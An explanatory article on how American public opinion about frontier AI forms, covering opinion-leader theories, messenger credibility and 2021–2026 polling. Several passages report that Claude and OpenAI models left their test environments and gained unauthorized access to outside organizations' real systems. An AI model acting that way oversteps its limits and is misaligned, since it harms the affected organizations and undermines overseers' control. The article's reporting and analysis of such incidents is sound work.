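# How public opinion about frontier AI forms, and what opinion leaders do to shape it

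## Terms, messengers and a short chronology

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the ones developers expect to build next. The best-known examples are the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They write, program and answer questions, and as "agents" they carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Public opinion about frontier AI covers what ordinary people expect and fear from these systems, and what they want governments and companies to do. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, pollsters have measured this opinion and advocates on several sides have tried to change it. Most of the research comes from the United States, and a finding about American voters may not hold in India or Germany.

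Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all or nearly all people. The meanings of terms in this debate can shift. "Frontier AI" covers different systems each year, so a person who answers a question about advanced AI in 2023 and again in 2026 has different systems in mind. In September 2026, President Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), so Americans who hear that phrase may now think of the assistant on a federal website.

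### Why people depend on others' word

People can check some claims about AI for themselves. A resident near a new data center can read their electricity bill, and anyone who uses a chatbot soon learns where it makes mistakes. Claims about where frontier AI is heading are harder to check. When someone predicts that AI systems five years from now will escape human control or cure most cancers, nobody can inspect those systems yet. Experience with this year's product is weak evidence because capabilities change so much from one release to the next.

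AI companies hold much of the evidence about existing systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how staff reviewed transcripts of the company's own tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained access to an outside organization's real systems. The public knows of these cases because the company published them. Even access to the models doesn't answer every question about them. Olah (2026), an Anthropic co-founder who leads research on what happens inside the models, told an audience at the Vatican that his team keeps finding things that are "mysterious, even unsettling." Specialists also disagree about the future, and neither the worried nor the unworried can point to past cases, because extinction would happen at most once.

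So most people ask who would know whether a claim is true, and whether that person has a reason to mislead them, instead of judging the claim themselves. This is sensible, and people treat doctors and mechanics the same way, though a mechanic's customer finds out within a week whether the car runs. With AI, judging the source is hard too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Skeptics suspect instead that companies play up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes. An outsider would need to hear the private conversations to choose between these accounts.

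### Belief, attitude, salience and action

A voter can think that AI may end humanity and still vote on prices. A belief is what a person thinks is true or likely, and this voter believes there is perhaps a one in ten chance of AI killing everyone. An attitude is a judgment for or against something, and hers is that AI companies should slow down. Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, for instance when voting. The cost of groceries matters most to her, and AI ranks perhaps sixth. Action is what a person does, and on election day she picks the candidate who promises cheaper electricity, without looking up his views on AI.

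This is reasonable, because she may see no difference between the candidates on AI or doubt that Congress can do much about it, while she pays for groceries every week. Real people have similar but less clear-cut mixtures of views. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, brought up "Terminator," the film in which robots come back and kill people, when reporters interviewed him for the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. But he worried most that self-driving trucks would take his job, and he saw nothing he could do to control the technology.

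Survey writers need a separate question for each of the four. To measure belief, they can ask how likely people think an outcome is, and to measure attitude, whether people support or oppose a law. For salience, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted to hear the congressional candidates in their district talk about, and let them answer in their own words. The voter in the example would write "prices," and her fear of extinction would not appear in the results. Action is the hardest to measure because people misremember what they did and mispredict what they will do. Votes, donations and petition signatures are better evidence where researchers can obtain them.

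Persuasion can therefore change one of these without changing the others. An expert might double the voter's estimate of extinction risk without affecting how she votes. A candidate might change her vote by tying data centers to her electricity bill, even if her beliefs about superintelligence stay the same. Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups tried something similar in 2026, when they spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

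### Who speaks, and what they stand to gain or lose

An opinion leader is a person whose view on a topic others use to form their own, such as a Nobel laureate or a well-read brother-in-law. An intermediary is anyone who relays and interprets an expert's message for an audience, such as a journalist, podcaster or pastor. The messenger is the person or body to whom the audience attributes the message. One person can fill several of these roles. In 2026 the podcaster Joe Rogan interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent AI safety advocate, as Understanding AI noted. Rogan was the intermediary. The messenger was Kokotajlo for listeners who remembered the message as his, and Rogan for those who remembered only hearing it from Rogan. The opinion leader was whichever of the two a listener then relied on to form a view.

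Many people form a view from less than a whole interview. A cue is a signal of where a trusted or distrusted person or party stands, which people use as a shortcut to an opinion. A loyal Republican may dismiss the danger of AI because Trump does, and a loyal Democrat may take it seriously for the same reason. A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes, such as jobs, children or extinction. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal papal letter to the Church and often the wider world, to AI. He framed AI as a matter of human dignity, work and war, as Lamb reported in *Pope Leo warns of AI fueling warfare in first major theological document* (2026). Sherrod Brown, running for the Senate in Ohio that year, framed a data center as a $2.5 billion giveaway to outside corporations and billionaires.

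Academic scientists rely on a reputation for care. Speaking publicly can bring them attention, funding and a hearing from legislators. It can also hurt them, because colleagues remember a dramatic forecast that fails, and a scientist whose laboratory depends on a company's grants has reason to soften any criticism of that company. Most have never worked with the unreleased systems that reporters ask them about.

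Company heads have seen those systems, and they have far more money at stake in what the public thinks. Basu reported that in a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's first public sale of shares, the company's leaders laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." A skeptic reads such a warning as advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. A sympathizer reads it as an admission against interest, since it invites regulation and may scare off buyers. A securities lawyer would add that companies selling shares have to disclose serious risks or face lawsuits. The warning is consistent with all three readings, so we can't tell the motive from its wording. Olah conceded that AI companies work under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing." Wagman (2026) quoted his remark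 in an opinion article, alongside a similar one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

Former employees of AI companies have inside knowledge and no longer depend on the companies for a salary. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions on its own. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril," according to Understanding AI. People who resign this way give up pay, and possibly shares and future work in the industry, which is a reason to think they are sincere but a weaker reason to think they are right. They may also gain an audience or a new career in advocacy. Those who quit in alarm are also a skewed sample of the staff, because colleagues who think the risk is small have no reason to resign over it and rarely make the news by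 staying.

Politicians have their offices at stake. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reported that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 campaigns, mainly to Republicans, while Public First, a political network with ties to Anthropic, backed candidates to promote stricter rules. Alex Bores, a former New York lawmaker, lost a House primary against heavy spending by the technology industry. Siding with the industry was also risky. Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina received $4.5 million in AI money and lost to Annie Andrews, whose advertisements called her "Data Center Darline," Newsweek reported. Republicans lost in many places and over many issues that night, so it is unclear whether the money caused Graham's defeat. Politicians can also have a personal stake. *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His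 Agenda*, a New Republic article hostile to Trump, reported that he launched a $500 billion AI venture with OpenAI and other backers and has spent millions of dollars on shares in companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

Most clergy have no financial stake in AI, and some people in the industry value them for that. Olah ended his Vatican speech by asking for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend," though he was speaking as a company insider, and Anthropic (2026) described the speech as part of its own initiative to widen the conversation about AI. Priests and pastors do risk their authority when they speak about AI. Churchgoers may resent a sermon on a subject that they regard as technical or partisan, and politicians answer back. Lamb recalled that after Pope Leo criticized US-Israeli strikes on Iran, Vice President JD Vance told him to "be careful when he talks about matters of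 theology," and a pope can expect similar warnings when he talks about AI.

Journalists gain readers from a frightening story and lose them, more slowly, from one that turns out to be wrong. They also need people at the AI companies to talk to them. Creators, who make videos, podcasts or posts for their own followers, depend even more directly on attention, and usually no editor checks their work before they publish it. Their main asset is that followers feel they know them. They put that at risk if they take money from an AI company, or from an advocacy group that wants AI stopped, and their followers only find out later.

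### Chronology

- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within months millions of people had talked with an AI system for the first time.
- March and May 2023: Researchers and company heads signed two open letters, one asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and the other ranking extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.
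- July 2026: OpenAI on July 21 and Anthropic on July 30 disclosed that their models had gone beyond test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.
- September 8, 2026: Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.
- September 14, 2026: President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax in posts on his Truth Social network, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026).
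- September 29, 2026: Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), described as voluntary.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats won both houses of Congress, as Franzen reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026), after campaigns in which opposition to data centers helped shape key races, as Chow wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

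### The kinds of evidence

The order of these events is weak evidence of what caused what. Coxon's posts came after a summer of bad news about AI agents, and the midterms came after both, as well as after many events unrelated to AI. To learn what changed people's minds, researchers have to combine methods, each suited to a different question.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
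|---|---|---|
| Theory | Work out the steps by which opinion could pass from experts to the public | How might a warning reach people who never hear the expert? |
| Polls | Put the same questions to a sample of the population | What do people expect of advanced AI, and how much does it matter to them? |
| Trust surveys | Ask people whom they believe | Whose word on AI do people say they would take? |
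| Experiments on the message | Randomly assign respondents to different texts and compare their answers | Does one frame change answers more than another? |
| Experiments on the messenger | Keep the text the same and change the name attached to it | Does it matter who delivers the message? |
| Studies of news and social media | Count whom reporters quote and trace who shares what | Whom does the public actually get to hear? |
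| A case report | Follow one event and its aftermath closely | What happened, and in what order, after one warning reached a mass audience? |
| Trends by party | Compare Republicans' and Democrats' answers over time | Do the parties' voters move apart once their leaders take sides? |
| Campaign evaluations | Look for changes in opinion or conduct after an organized effort | Did a campaign spread a safety norm, a shared expectation about how AI developers should behave? |
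| Diffusion models | Describe mathematically how an idea or practice spreads through a population | How fast and how far might a belief or a norm travel, and under what conditions? |

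## Theories of how opinion passes from experts to the public

Most people with a view on superintelligence have never read a researcher's paper or heard a researcher speak at length. They got their view from other people or from a headline. Social scientists studied how this happens decades before frontier AI existed, using examples such as presidential elections, an atomic submarine and a reactor accident. Four of their theories apply most directly to AI, and more than one can be right because they explain partly different things. The two-step flow is about who passes a message on, the receive-accept-sample model is about which listeners change their minds, source credibility is about whether listeners trust the speaker, and the social amplification of risk is about why one event causes more alarm than another.

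### The two-step flow

During the 1940 presidential campaign, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed the same voters in Erie County, Ohio, to follow how they made up their minds. Their study covered 2,400 people between May and October, according to Out of the Question's *Classic Media Studies from the 1930s and ‘40s (A Sampling)*. Voters who changed their minds often credited another person, although many scholars at the time pictured the radio audience as isolated individuals whom broadcasters could easily sway. In *The People's Choice* (1944), Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet suggested that ideas travel in two steps, from the media to opinion leaders and from them to people who follow politics less closely.

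*Where Are Opinion Leaders Leading Us?* (Katz, 2015), which looks back on seventy years of an idea Katz helped develop, describes these opinion leaders as ordinary people who were politically savvy, gregarious and found in every social class. In the case of AI, such a person would more likely be a cousin who works in software than a Nobel laureate.

Lazarsfeld planned to study personal influence more closely in Decatur, Illinois, in the summer of 1945. Lingua Franca's *Do the People Choose?* recounts that the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who ran the fieldwork, had to write new questions in a hurry that August, when the United States dropped two atomic bombs and Japan surrendered. The sample was 718 women over 16, according to Kollar. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld published the results in *Personal Influence* (1955), which covered shopping, fashion, films and public affairs.

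They identified opinion leaders by asking the women whether other people came to them for advice, and by reconstructing actual changes of mind. When a woman said that someone had influenced her, an interviewer tried to find that person and get their account. The leaders followed the media more closely than the people they influenced did, and this is the main evidence for the two steps.

The evidence was weakest on public affairs, which is the part that matters for AI. In *Media Sociology*, Gitlin (1978) pointed out that 58 percent of the Decatur women's changes of opinion on public affairs involved no personal contact they could remember. Only 37 percent of the people named as influencers on public affairs confirmed that role, against 71 percent for shopping. Gitlin also objected to how the researchers had found their "experts" on public affairs. They had asked the women to name someone who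 kept up with the news, so they found people who followed the broadcasters. Gitlin thought it was a mistake to credit these people with influence that came from the broadcasts.

Gitlin concluded that the theory collapses for public affairs. I think a more cautious reading fits the numbers better.

People remembered a conversation behind 42 percent of the changes, but they may have forgotten other conversations or imitated a friend without noticing. Katz notes that what looks like influence can also be people dropping friends who disagree with them and finding others who don't. That would make personal influence look stronger than it is.

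Other critics doubted that people need others to tell them the news. Deutschmann and Danielson (1960), in *Diffusion of Knowledge of the Major News Story*, telephoned households in three American cities about a day after each of three big stories: President Eisenhower's stroke, the launch of the satellite Explorer I and Alaskan statehood. They asked people where they had first heard the news and, if it was from a newspaper or broadcast, whether someone had pointed it out. About one in seven had first heard from another person, with the share ranging from 2 to 23 percent across samples. News of a great shock may spread differently in a close community. Deutschmann and Danielson cite an earlier study in which 85 percent of college students had learned of President Roosevelt's death by word of mouth.

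People can get news from one source and rely on another to interpret it. For example, a person can learn from television that a researcher has quit Anthropic, then ask a cousin who works in software whether to worry. Katz writes that later versions of the theory treat the opinion leader as this kind of interpreter or critic, though he concedes that researchers have mostly not tested them. Lance Bennett and Jarol Manheim argued in 2006 that media tailored to each user had made such interpreters unnecessary. That seems too strong, since Serafino, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of flows in social media uncovers a new multi-step model*, found direct, two-step and longer paths together on Twitter.

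The age of an issue may matter too. Gitlin quotes Joseph Klapper, a student of Lazarsfeld's who became head of research at CBS Television, as saying that the media are so effective at creating opinions about new issues because the audience has no opinion to defend and the opinion leaders don't have one yet either. Klapper's example was Fidel Castro, whose name probably fewer than 2 percent of Americans knew a few months before he took power. A year later most Americans had much the same opinion of him, which they could hardly have got anywhere but the media. Frontier AI was new in this sense in 2022 and is much less so now, so personal influence should matter more than it did then.

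If the two-step flow holds for frontier AI, people who miss an expert's warning but often talk with someone who follows AI news should shift toward that person's view of the warning, while equally inattentive people without such a contact should hardly change their views. Researchers could test this by interviewing people before and after a warning, along with the people they talk to, as the Decatur study did. If both groups' views changed by the same amount, the conversations would be having no added effect.

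### The receive-accept-sample model

Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) starts from the observation that people rarely have fixed opinions on specific issues and instead put together an answer when someone asks.

His model has three stages. First, people receive a message, which means they come across it and understand it. Those who are more engaged with an issue receive more. Second, they accept or reject the message. According to the course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model*, people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to see the conflict. Third, they sample from the considerations they have accepted when they answer a survey question. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, they average over whichever considerations come to mind most easily, and those are the recent ones.

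Attention to politics therefore makes people more likely to hear a message, but also more likely to reject it if their side opposes it. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once they have received it. Suppose a scientist calls for strict federal control of AI companies, and the audience is voters who dislike regulation. The first column of results below uses plausible made-up numbers for this case, and the other two each change one assumption.

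| Political attention | Unwelcome message, ordinary coverage | Unwelcome message, weeks of front pages | Welcome message, ordinary coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% |
| Middle | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% | 0.95 × 0.6 = 57% | 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% |
| High | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% | 0.99 × 0.2 = 20% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |

With ordinary coverage, moderately attentive people change their opinions most. The least attentive would accept nearly any message but hear few, while the most attentive hear nearly all of them but reject this one because they recognize it as the other side's. In the simplest algebraic version, attention *a* runs from 0 to 1, reception equals *a* and acceptance equals 1 − *a*, so the chance of opinion change is *a*(1 − *a*), which is largest when *a* is one half. This pattern changes with the coverage and the message. The least attentive move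 most when almost nobody can miss the coverage, and the most attentive move most when the message is welcome. The average change across the whole public is therefore weak evidence of how a warning worked.

Voters learn which messages are unwelcome largely from cues. Zaller's later essay, *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), used a 2008 survey of registered voters to show that Republicans and Democrats differed most among the best informed. Among well-informed people, 73 percent of those who did not favor higher taxes on the rich wanted to limit abortion, compared with 16 percent of those who favored such taxes. The two issues have no logical connection, which suggests that many people took both positions from their party. Zaller admits that the pattern alone can't prove this, because informed people might also reason their way to similar conclusions from shared values.

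In the essay, Zaller also retracts a claim that matters for anyone who hopes scientists will lead opinion on AI. His 1992 book included a parable about an imaginary country, Purple Land, where science-minded elites come up with the ideas that parties pass down to voters. He now thinks that interest groups, political intellectuals and perhaps ambitious politicians do more to start new party policies. Opinion may still form from the top down, he writes, but "science-minded elites are not the top." He accepts two other limits on leaders' influence. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that voters adopt their party's position in surveys but give it little weight when they choose a candidate. And politicians often follow opinions that they expect voters to have. President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would throw him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, though polls showed no strong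 public commitment to preventing that. A senator who turns against data centers may likewise be following the opinions he or she expects voters to have.

Zaller's model implies that opinion about frontier AI should not divide by party while party leaders are silent or split. Once they take opposite sides, a gap should open and be widest among people who follow politics closely. A large gap before the leaders disagreed, or one just as large among people who ignore politics, would be evidence against the model. But Zaller allows that trusted figures outside the parties, such as the singer Bono and the radio host Rush Limbaugh, can also give cues. A defender of the model could always explain an early gap by finding some podcaster who had already taken a side, so a fair test has to list the cue-givers in advance.

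### Source credibility

In a classic experiment, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students short articles on four disputed topics and changed only the source named at the end. Of the students who read an article arguing that an atomic submarine was or wasn't feasible, half saw the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the class considered trustworthy, and the rest saw *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, which 1 percent considered trustworthy.

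Students learned the same number of facts whichever name they saw, but the name affected what they believed. The share of cases in which students moved toward the article's conclusion, minus the share in which they moved away, was 23 percent for trusted sources and 6.6 percent for distrusted ones. For the article on the submarine, the figures were 36 percent and zero. On the future of movie theaters, though, a gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine.

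Four weeks later the difference had almost vanished. The net change had fallen to about 12 percent for trusted sources and risen to about 14 percent for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss called this a "sleeper effect," a term from earlier work by Hovland and others. They thought the students remembered the argument but stopped connecting it with its source. They expected no such effect when a speaker and a position are so closely associated that one brings the other to mind, which may well be true of a famous AI executive. The main results come from only 61 students, who had to read what the experimenters handed them. Because every article had either a trusted or a distrusted name, the results don't show whether naming Oppenheimer increased belief or naming *Pravda* reduced it.

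Psychologists usually divide credibility into expertise (whether the speaker is in a position to know) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker will honestly say what they know). The students thought Oppenheimer had both. On AI, the two qualities are often found in different people. Company heads have the better claim to expertise, and clergy to trustworthiness.

A speaker can gain trust by arguing against their own interest. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) give the example of a politician addressing environmentalists. Listeners can attribute her praise for environmental rules to her wish for their votes, but if she criticizes the rules, they infer that the facts must have been strong enough to overcome that wish. They write that research has consistently found that people consider such a speaker more trustworthy and the message more valid. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot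 Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that even a convicted criminal could persuade people when he argued for stronger courts.

How much a warning should change a listener's mind depends on the motive she attributes to the speaker. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and a 60 percent chance that the head of the company would warn the public if it were. If she believes that warnings lose him customers, so that he would give one only 10 percent of the time about a safe system, then by Bayes's rule a warning should raise her estimate of the danger to 40 percent. If she believes that warnings are good marketing, and that he would give one about a safe system half the time, her estimate should rise only to about 12 percent. A warning from a speaker who lacks the expertise to tell a dangerous system from a safe one should not change her estimate, even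 if he is honest, because he would warn equally often about both.

Company heads who warn about their own product should therefore gain credibility when they seem to speak against their interest, and lose it when the warning looks like marketing or an attempt to get rules that hamper competitors. A survey experiment could show all respondents the same warning, but tell some that the proposed rules would cost the company money and others that the rules would shut out its rivals. If both groups trusted the speaker equally, this part of the theory would fail for AI. Real warnings are a weaker test because people disagree about the motive, as they do about the risk warnings in Anthropic's leaked prospectus.

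### The social amplification of risk

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter rules and stronger opposition to nuclear power, and it cost companies unconnected to the plant a great deal of money. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, causes thousands of deaths from lung cancer every year but alarms few people. Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues tried to explain such mismatches between harm and alarm in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988).

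The social amplification of risk framework compares news of an event to an electronic signal. The news passes through "stations," such as scientists, reporters, government agencies, activist groups and friends. Each station selects some of the information, interprets it and passes it on, which can strengthen or weaken the signal. The signal tends to grow stronger when there is a lot of information about the event, experts dispute it in public, the accounts are dramatic, the event carries symbolic associations, as anything nuclear did after Hiroshima, or people take it as a sign of worse to come. The consequences then spread outward like ripples, from those directly affected to the company, the rest of the industry and sometimes other technologies.

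The framework was built for events like the July 2026 disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. People who see an AI model's break-in at an outside organization as a sign that developers can't control their systems will consider the damage done that day the least important part of the story. They will be less alarmed, and will pass on a less dramatic account, if they see it as an ordinary software failure.

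The amplifier metaphor has a weakness because it implies a true level of risk that public concern can be measured against. Epidemiologists can estimate deaths from radon and compare them with public concern, but there is no agreed figure for extinction risk from AI. A skeptic sees a small risk amplified by the press, while a worried researcher sees a large one that the public has barely noticed. Researchers can also fit the framework to almost any outcome after the fact, by calling a strong reaction amplification and a weak one attenuation.

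Its more specific parts do allow a prediction. Among AI incidents that cause similar damage, those with heavier coverage, open disputes between experts and a more dramatic story should raise public concern more, and some of that concern should extend to AI companies that weren't involved. The prediction would be wrong if concern depended on the damage regardless of coverage, or were limited to the company involved. It is hard to test because reporters write more about what already worries their readers, so coverage and concern could rise together even if coverage had no effect. The best test would compare pairs of similar incidents in which one got little coverage for an unrelated reason, such as becoming public on election day.

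## Polls: what people expect of advanced AI and how much it matters to them

Zaller's model and the amplification framework both predict how concern about AI changes over time. Researchers can test those predictions only with polls that repeat the same question with similar samples for years. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that such polls are rare.

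### Concern since 2021

Pew Research Center has the longest yearly series on general concern. It asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The figures are percentages.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
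| Equally concerned and excited | 45 | 46 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| More excited than concerned | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time millions of Americans first tried ChatGPT. Concern has hardly changed since, even though 48 percent of adults in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 33 percent in 2023 (Pew dropped a short preamble from the question in 2026). This suggests that hearing more about AI isn't enough to make people more worried. The total also stayed steady while concern shifted in opposite directions among Republicans and Democrats. Pew ran the latest survey in June 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins, so it doesn't show how people reacted to them.

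Someone answering Pew's question may be thinking of customer service bots or a child's homework, so their answer is weak evidence of what they think about superintelligence.

Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "more harm" fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. So Gallup found Americans warming to AI in the same two years in which Pew found no change. Both can be right, because a person can think chatbots do as much good as harm and still feel uneasy about AI's future effects. Both pollsters found few enthusiasts, and only 9 percent told Gallup in 2026 that AI does more good than harm.

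### Capability and timing

Twice a year since January 2021, YouGov has asked about 1,000 American adults which statement they most agree with: that most robots are already more intelligent than humans, that robots will be able to overtake humans in the future, or that robots never will. Respondents can also choose "none of these" or "don't know" (Our World in Data, *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future*, 2026). The word "robots" has become ambiguous, since a person who pictures a factory machine may answer differently from one who pictures ChatGPT.

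More recent questions do not use that word. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 Americans whether any technology will become more intelligent than people. Nineteen percent said this had already happened, 46 percent thought it likely to happen eventually and 23 percent thought it unlikely. YouGov also reports that the share who think computers are more intelligent than people has doubled since 2022.

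In July 2026, YouGov asked whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person, and 33 percent said better. Five months earlier, 19 percent had said AI was more intelligent than people. That is a higher bar than thinking better than the average person, so the increase probably overstates how many people changed their minds.

People's views of AI also depend on the task. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, 42 percent said AI translates better than professional translators and 22 percent said worse. For therapy, 11 percent said better and 58 percent said worse. Gallup found that the share of people who think AI does worse than humans at driving, financial advice and medical advice fell between 2023 and 2026. Most of those who changed their answers now say AI is about as good as a person, and few say it is better.

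Americans had expectations about the timing of advanced AI before ChatGPT. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, published in January 2019, reported that the American public saw a 54 percent chance that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human within ten years. In a later survey by the polling company Public First, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56 percent a year before. The GovAI figure is a probability that people estimated, while the Public First figure is the share of people who expect something to happen, so the two are not directly comparable. If every American thought the chance was 54 percent, all of them could say they expected it, and the share would be 100 percent.

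### Jobs and loss of control

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the share is growing. Pew asks about the next 20 years and found 71 percent in 2026, up from 64 percent in 2024. Gallup asks about the next ten years and found 79 percent in 2026, up from 73 percent in 2025. Quinnipiac University (2026) found 70 percent in March 2026, up from 56 percent eleven months earlier. The levels aren't comparable because the questions differ, but all three pollsters found a rise from their own earlier results, which is better evidence of a change than a rise in one pollster's results would be.

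Loss of control worries people too, at least when a pollster brings it up. In an October 2025 poll for Yahoo, 63 percent said AI would likely become too advanced for humans to control (YouGov, 2025). But when Pew let people name the main risks in their own words, they mostly talked about damage to human abilities and relationships. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that a notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as Ron Theusch did in Minnesota. She said no comparable film had prepared people to fear the smartphone.

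### The public and the experts

Pew also surveyed about 1,000 AI experts and more than 5,000 American adults. According to Wiblin, 56 percent of the public were highly concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 25 percent of the experts. Nearly 80 percent of the experts thought people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or more. Only 27 percent of the public said they did, though Yam pointed out that people don't always notice when they're dealing with AI.

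Only 21 percent of people told Pew that AI is made out to be a bigger deal than it is, so a belief that AI is overhyped doesn't explain the public's pessimism. Another 36 percent said AI gets too little attention, and 36 percent said descriptions of it are about right.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares how 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rated short scenarios such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat." Each person judged how likely, risky, beneficial and desirable 15 of the 71 scenarios were. On average, the experts considered the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The two groups gave similar ratings to AI making medical diagnoses but very different ratings to AI deciding legal cases.

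When judging whether a scenario was good or bad overall, experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did. The two groups would therefore still disagree about what is desirable even if the public accepted all of the experts' estimates, so explaining the technology probably wouldn't close the gap.

These experts chose to work on AI, so they unsurprisingly like it more than other people do. On average they are optimistic, mostly about uses such as medicine and work, but a minority are worried. Brauner and colleagues cite a survey from a decade ago by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which most AI experts expected superintelligence between 2040 and 2050 and a third thought it would turn out bad or extremely bad. In July 2025, Elon University's *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035* (2025) compared 1,005 American adults with several hundred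 experts. The public was more negative about AI's effects on curiosity and decision-making, and more likely to answer "don't know."

### Age, job and personal use

Young adults' opinions of AI have worsened fastest. In Gallup's surveys, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026, well above the average for all adults. Polls conflict on whether young people are more pessimistic about jobs. Quinnipiac University found Generation Z the most pessimistic, but CBS News (2026) and Gallup found younger people somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses.

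Treating young adults as one group may hide differences in their views of AI. In a January 2026 poll by Research!America (2026), an alliance that promotes medical research, 60 percent of 18- to 24-year-olds chose a statement stressing AI's risks over one stressing its benefits, compared with 37 percent of 25- to 34-year-olds. People starting out may face a harder job market than those already settled in a career, which could explain some of the gap, but it could also be partly chance because each age group is a small slice of the sample.

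People who know AI better tend to rate its abilities higher, but they aren't clearly less afraid of it. In YouGov's survey, 54 percent of people who had ever worked in technology thought it likely that some technology would eventually become more intelligent than people, compared with 46 percent of all adults. They were about as likely as everyone else to be concerned that technology would end the human race (43 and 41 percent).

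People can find chatbots helpful without being hopeful about AI in general. In YouGov's October 2025 poll, 85 percent of those who had used a chatbot found it helpful, but among all adults, 47 percent expected AI's effects on humanity to be mostly negative and only 10 percent mostly positive. Fewer adults, 32 percent, expected mostly negative effects on their own lives. These figures don't show how using AI affects opinion, because people who like AI are more likely to use it in the first place.

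### Britain and other countries

British workers make the same distinction between themselves and everyone else. Opinium surveyed 2,000 British adults in April 2026 for King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Fifty-seven percent thought AI would cause widespread unemployment, and 22 percent thought it would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest. But 55 percent of workers weren't worried about losing their own job to AI. Graduates were more worried than other workers (45 percent compared with 34 percent), which makes sense if they do the kind of office work that chatbots do best.

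Nearly half of employers thought AI would create at least as many jobs as it destroys, compared with 17 percent of the public. University students were more positive than the public about AI's effect on humanity, but a third of them expected civil unrest. Men were more positive than women, including among students.

In an older YouGov survey, 21 percent of Britons thought robots had already overtaken humans in intelligence, 38 percent thought they would in time and 20 percent doubted that they ever would. In October 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023) reported that 50 percent expected robots to become more intelligent and 19 percent did not, about the same share of skeptics as before.

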